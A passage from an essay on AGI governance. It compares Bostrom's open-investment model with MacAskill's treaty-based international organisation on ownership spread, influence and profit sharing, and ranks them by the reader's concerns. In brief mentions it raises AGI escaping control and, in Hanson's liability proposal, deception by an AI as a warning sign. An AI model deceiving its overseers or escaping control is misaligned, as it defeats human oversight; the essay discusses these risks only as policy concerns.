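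This figure is not strictly comparable with OGI's apparently much worse 0.90 to 0.92. OGI's figure counts the differences between rich and poor people in the same country, while the international organisation's figure assumes there are none. Suppose Americans owned 60% of an AGI company, people in the eight other founding countries owned 15% and the rest of the world owned 25%. If everyone within a group owned an equal share, OGI's coefficient would be about 0.68, so the assumption could account for most of the apparent gap.

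Assuming an even spread of the 33% is also optimistic, because 23% would be for sale to whoever could pay. If American companies bought all of that 23% and their owners were spread evenly over the US population, the coefficient would rise to about 0.84. An international organisation would still have one advantage, because governments would receive most of its profits and could spend them on all their citizens, including those who will never own shares, though whether they did so would depend on the government.

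Profits are only part of the benefit. Bostrom notes that competition under OGI-N could reduce the companies' profits, but customers around the world would then gain from lower prices. MacAskill's monopoly would have more profit to share but less reason to keep prices low. His draft treaty offers cooperative non-members other benefits, including a fair share of newly valuable resources and a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, which might be worth more to a small country than its equity.

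Bostrom applies his comparison to influence as well as money, but Anthropic's listing weakens the comparison for influence. The company's seven founders have 50.1% of the general vote. If the other votes are as unequally distributed as world share ownership, the coefficient for votes is 0.95 to 0.96, about the same as for a US national project. The coefficient is a crude measure of influence, though, because it ignores who can win a vote. For example, the United States would win every ordinary vote in MacAskill's plan.

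### Other objections to open investment

Some critics complain that OGI changes very little and leaves the companies to do as they like. Bostrom replies that governments would still regulate the companies, perhaps very closely. He adds that the model is a reason to resist changes for the worse, such as nationalisation. This is a fair defence of OGI as a way to avoid something worse, but it doesn't make the model much of an improvement on what exists now.

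Another complaint is that OGI does nothing about people misusing AGI or about AGI escaping control. Bostrom answers that all the models share the risk of AGI escaping control, and that the company and the government would each have a chance to stop a dangerous system. He also says the government could watch for a company trying to seize power. One critic replied that not every option shares the control problem, because halting development before superintelligence would address it directly. Bostrom accepts that OGI is the wrong choice for someone who wants to stop AGI completely, but he thinks successful alignment is more likely than a shutdown.

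Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objects to OGI on moral grounds. He argues that founders and early investors of AGI companies have made a catastrophe more likely, and that OGI would legitimise rewarding them with enormous wealth or influence. He thinks this would be unfair and would encourage others to take similar risks. He says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion (it was worth more than $1 trillion in November 2026), because he didn't want to contribute to the risk of catastrophe.

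Bostrom replied that these people invested their time and money under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He thought praise and blame were better responses to what they had done. Governments could still add tax brackets under OGI, such as an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, but tax rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation.

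This is a better reply to the demand for punishment than to the worry about incentives. A rule that governments announced now would not be retroactive for future investors, and a tax on large gains would not distinguish careful companies from reckless ones. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a better-targeted rule, under which a company whose AI caused harm would owe more for each warning sign, such as deception by the AI or negligent monitoring. If each sign doubled the damages, five signs would multiply them by 32. This rule would be compatible with OGI and could punish companies for smaller accidents before a catastrophe that left nobody able to sue.

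Wei Dai's objection applies somewhat less to MacAskill's plan, because its contractors would not own the models. But the founders and early investors would keep what they had already gained, and companies would probably demand good terms for giving up their own frontier models.

### How the ranking changes

Someone who cares only about the five measures has good reason to prefer OGI, at least in its mild form. The values these measures leave out do not all favour the international organisation, and some favour one version of OGI over the other.

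| Main concern | Favours | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to pause | Intelsat for AGI or OGI-1 | Rivals abroad are far behind or also slow down |
| Keeping any one developer from becoming too powerful | OGI-N | The government regulates the companies without seizing them |
| Limiting American control | Intelsat for AGI | The treaty includes the founders' consent rule |
| Sharing profits with poorer countries | Intelsat for AGI | Rich investors don't buy most of the equity on sale |
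| Low prices | OGI-N | Several companies remain competitive |
| Not rewarding those who took the risks | Intelsat for AGI, slightly | Contractors don't negotiate a large share of the profits |

The size of the benefit matters as well as its direction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the international organisation would improve the world's prospects by 10 points but has a 5% chance of being set up, while a mild version of OGI would improve them by one point and has a 60% chance. The expected benefit is then 0.5 points for the organisation and 0.6 for OGI. If someone cares twice as much about safety and shared control, and so puts the organisation's benefit at 20 points, its expected benefit rises to 1.0, which is higher than OGI's. Two people could therefore agree that an international organisation is unlikely and still disagree about whether it is worth pursuing.

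Such a calculation can also overestimate or underestimate the value of trying to create the organisation. If AGI arrives before the organisation is ready, the benefit could fall almost to zero. But allied pressure for a treaty could be worthwhile even if it led only to a better inspection agreement and the organisation was never created.
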